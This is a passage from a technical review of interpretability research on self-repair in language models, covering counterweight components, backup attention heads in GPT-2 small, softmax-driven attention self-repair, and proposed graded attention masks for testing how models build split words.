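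A counterweight has a negative $\gamma_r$, so it contributes more as the signal weakens. A backup's contribution would instead stay flat until the backup switched on, and then rise.

They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of a component's range of response, and the out-of-sample $R^2$ was between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Of the 81 components that the chosen neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The models' weights alone predicted fairly well which components would respond most, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82.

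These results count against a sudden switch, at least for these components on this task. But predicting a point halfway between two fitted doses is a fairly easy test, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might pass it too. They also chose components whose outputs favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity, so we can't infer how common counterweights are in general. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

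The two accounts make different predictions about weak interventions. Suppose a signal adds 3 to a logit and a counterweight, which shrinks in proportion to the signal, subtracts 2.1. Deleting the signal then lowers the logit by 0.9, and halving it lowers the logit by 0.45. If instead a backup adds 2.1, but only once more than half of the signal is gone, deleting the signal still lowers the logit by 0.9, but halving it lowers the logit by 1.5 (author's example). A weak intervention therefore avoids compensation only if the compensation starts past a threshold.

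The study also shows that ordinary ablations don't control the dose. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −3 on the true statement, which triples the signal and reverses it, and a dose of +3 on the false statement, which triples the signal without reversing it (author's calculation). Averaging the results over both statements would hide the fact that the two interventions were opposite.

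### Removing a circuit and its backups

Another way to deal with compensation is to find the components responsible and remove them too. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conditional Co-Ablation* for the name task in GPT-2 small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads normally produce much of the preference for the right name, but removing them lowered the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight known backup heads made up for most of the loss by increasing their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

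To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each remaining head twice, first in the intact model and then after removing the primary set $S$. They ranked the heads by the increase:

$$\text{growth}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

Here $\delta_u$ is the change in the model's logits from removing head $u$ alone, $\delta_{u \mid S}$ is the further change from removing $u$ after removing $S$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. They prove that measurements of single heads in the intact model can't always distinguish a completely dormant backup from a head that does nothing useful.

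The ranking separated the eight backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Gong and colleagues also tried removing 16 other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage their removal caused, and the score fell to 0.40. The result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage that does.

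They then removed the primary heads and held the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads couldn't respond to the removal. The gap between the names fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 (± 0.37) when they held eight random heads instead. This is good evidence that the chosen heads' response had been supporting the answer. The method looks less precise on other tasks. The growth score agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

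Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, which seems to conflict with the idea of counterweights that are always active. But their measurements fit a gradual response quite well, since the eight heads already contributed 0.57 before the removal and their response grew as more of the primary heads were removed (author's inference).

### Two edges with the same information

Compensation can also happen inside a single attention head. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. It happens because the softmax redistributes a blocked edge's weight to the remaining edges. In their example, a head reads from three positions with values 1, 1 and 0.

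| Blocked positions | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Blocking only one of the first two edges doesn't change the output, because the other edge takes over its weight and delivers the same value. Yet the two edges together determine the whole output. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad of two soldiers. Stopping only one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither is responsible for the death.

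The formula for a knockout's effect on a head, $m' - m = a_b(m' - v_b)$, gives the same result, because the change is zero whenever the remaining mix $m'$ equals the blocked value $v_b$, however large the weight $a_b$ was (author's observation). Setting the first weight to zero after the softmax would instead lower the output to 0.5, because the second weight wouldn't grow. An edge that matters when its weight is zeroed after the softmax, but not when it is knocked out, may therefore have a duplicate (author's inference).

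Edin and colleagues looked for such cases in real models by selecting large attention weights whose positions had nearly the same influence on the output. They found cases in every input, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, blocking the two highest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of blocking each alone.

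Something similar could happen in a split word. The relays that Busigin and Pinter found in long words are partly redundant, so blocking a single edge might have little effect even if the model needs the information it carries. Yang and colleagues blocked all the edges within a canonical token at once, so this kind of redundancy couldn't have hidden an effect in their experiment. But later positions could still attend to each character, and the model could have compensated there, reducing the harm (author's inference).

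### Weakening attention within a word

None of these studies of self-repair tested how models assemble words, so applying their results to words is an inference. McGrath and colleagues found that replacing early attention layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect on the answer, so we can learn little from their 70% figure about the early layers, where the pieces of a word combine.

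Busigin and Pinter have already tried a graded intervention on split words. They multiplied the output of the Layer 1 MLP at the last piece by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at the normal strength of 1, then declined. Even with this output removed, the state stayed fairly close to that of the whole word, which may mean that other layers partly compensated (author's inference).

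A graded mask would do the same for attention (author's proposal). Instead of setting the scores between the pieces to minus infinity, researchers would subtract a finite amount $\beta$. If a head at one position gives a total weight $w$ to the earlier pieces of its word, the new weight is

$$w' = \frac{w\,e^{-\beta}}{w\,e^{-\beta} + 1 - w}$$

The same $\beta$ has very different effects on different heads. With $\beta = 2$, a weight of 0.5 falls to 0.12, but a weight of 0.9 only falls to 0.55. This is the problem of uncontrolled doses again. To keep the same fraction $k$ of the weight everywhere, researchers should choose

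$$\beta = \ln\frac{1 - kw}{k(1 - w)}$$

separately for each head and position, using the weight just before the subtraction. The output of the head is then a straight-line function of $k$ for given inputs, so any bend in the final result comes from later processing or from interactions between layers (author's derivation).

Researchers could run this at $k$ = 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 and record the log-odds of the right answer. The shape of the curve would narrow down the explanations (author's proposal):

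- If the harm grows steadily from the first reduction, the answer depends on the strength of the signal between the pieces. Proportional compensation could still make the slope too shallow.
- If there is almost no harm until the attention is nearly gone, a weak signal is enough, or another route carries the same information until it can no longer cope.
- If the harm peaks at a partial mask and then shrinks, something probably takes over only after a large loss. Counterweights with a fixed slope wouldn't produce this pattern.
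- If the curve stays flat all the way to $k = 0$, the model either doesn't need this attention for the question or fully compensates for its loss.

A matched control mask should go through the same steps, since general disruption can also grow smoothly with the dose.

### Closing the later route as well

If the curve is flat, later positions may have combined the pieces themselves. To test this, researchers could apply two attention masks, separately and together (author's proposal). The first blocks attention among the pieces. The second stops every position after the word from reading any piece except the last, so if "unhappiness" is split into "un", "h" and "appiness", those positions can read only "appiness". Both masks apply at every layer.

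With both masks in place, "un" and "h" can't influence anything outside their own positions. This would harm the performance of any model that relies on those pieces, so a large drop under the combined mask is not by itself evidence of word-building. The size of the drop shows how much the answer depends on the pieces and gives a scale for judging the separate masks. The table gives the author's interpretation of the main outcomes.

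| Mask among the pieces | Mask on later reading | Both masks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Little harm | Large harm | Either route is enough |
| Large harm | Little harm | Large harm | Later positions rely on what the last piece has gathered |
| Little harm | Large harm | Large harm | Later positions combine the pieces themselves |
| Large harm | Large harm | Large harm | The model needs both routes, or the masks disrupt it in general |
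| Little harm | Little harm | Little harm | The answer doesn't need the earlier pieces |

An ordinary knockout would be misleading in the case shown in the first row. The model may well assemble the word at its last piece in normal use, but it can also work without doing so, and blocking attention among the pieces therefore has little effect. The second row would be the strongest evidence that the model builds words, although the model might store a list of the pieces at the last piece rather than a single representation of the word.

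If $H$ is the harm in log-odds, the interaction

$$I = H_{\text{both}} - H_{\text{pieces}} - H_{\text{later}}$$

measures how far the two routes can replace each other. It is clearly positive in the first row, just as removing the primary heads and their backups together did more damage than the separate removals. Control masks of the same size should give a smaller interaction, because two unrelated disturbances can also add up to more than their sum.

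Researchers could also adapt the growth score to find where the compensation happens. They would mask attention among the pieces and rank the heads at later positions by how much more their removal matters with the mask than without it. If the top heads attend from the next word to the separate pieces, the model is probably assembling the word at that later position. If they attend to an earlier mention of the same word, the model is retrieving a copy, and the experiment needs prompts without an earlier mention (author's proposal).
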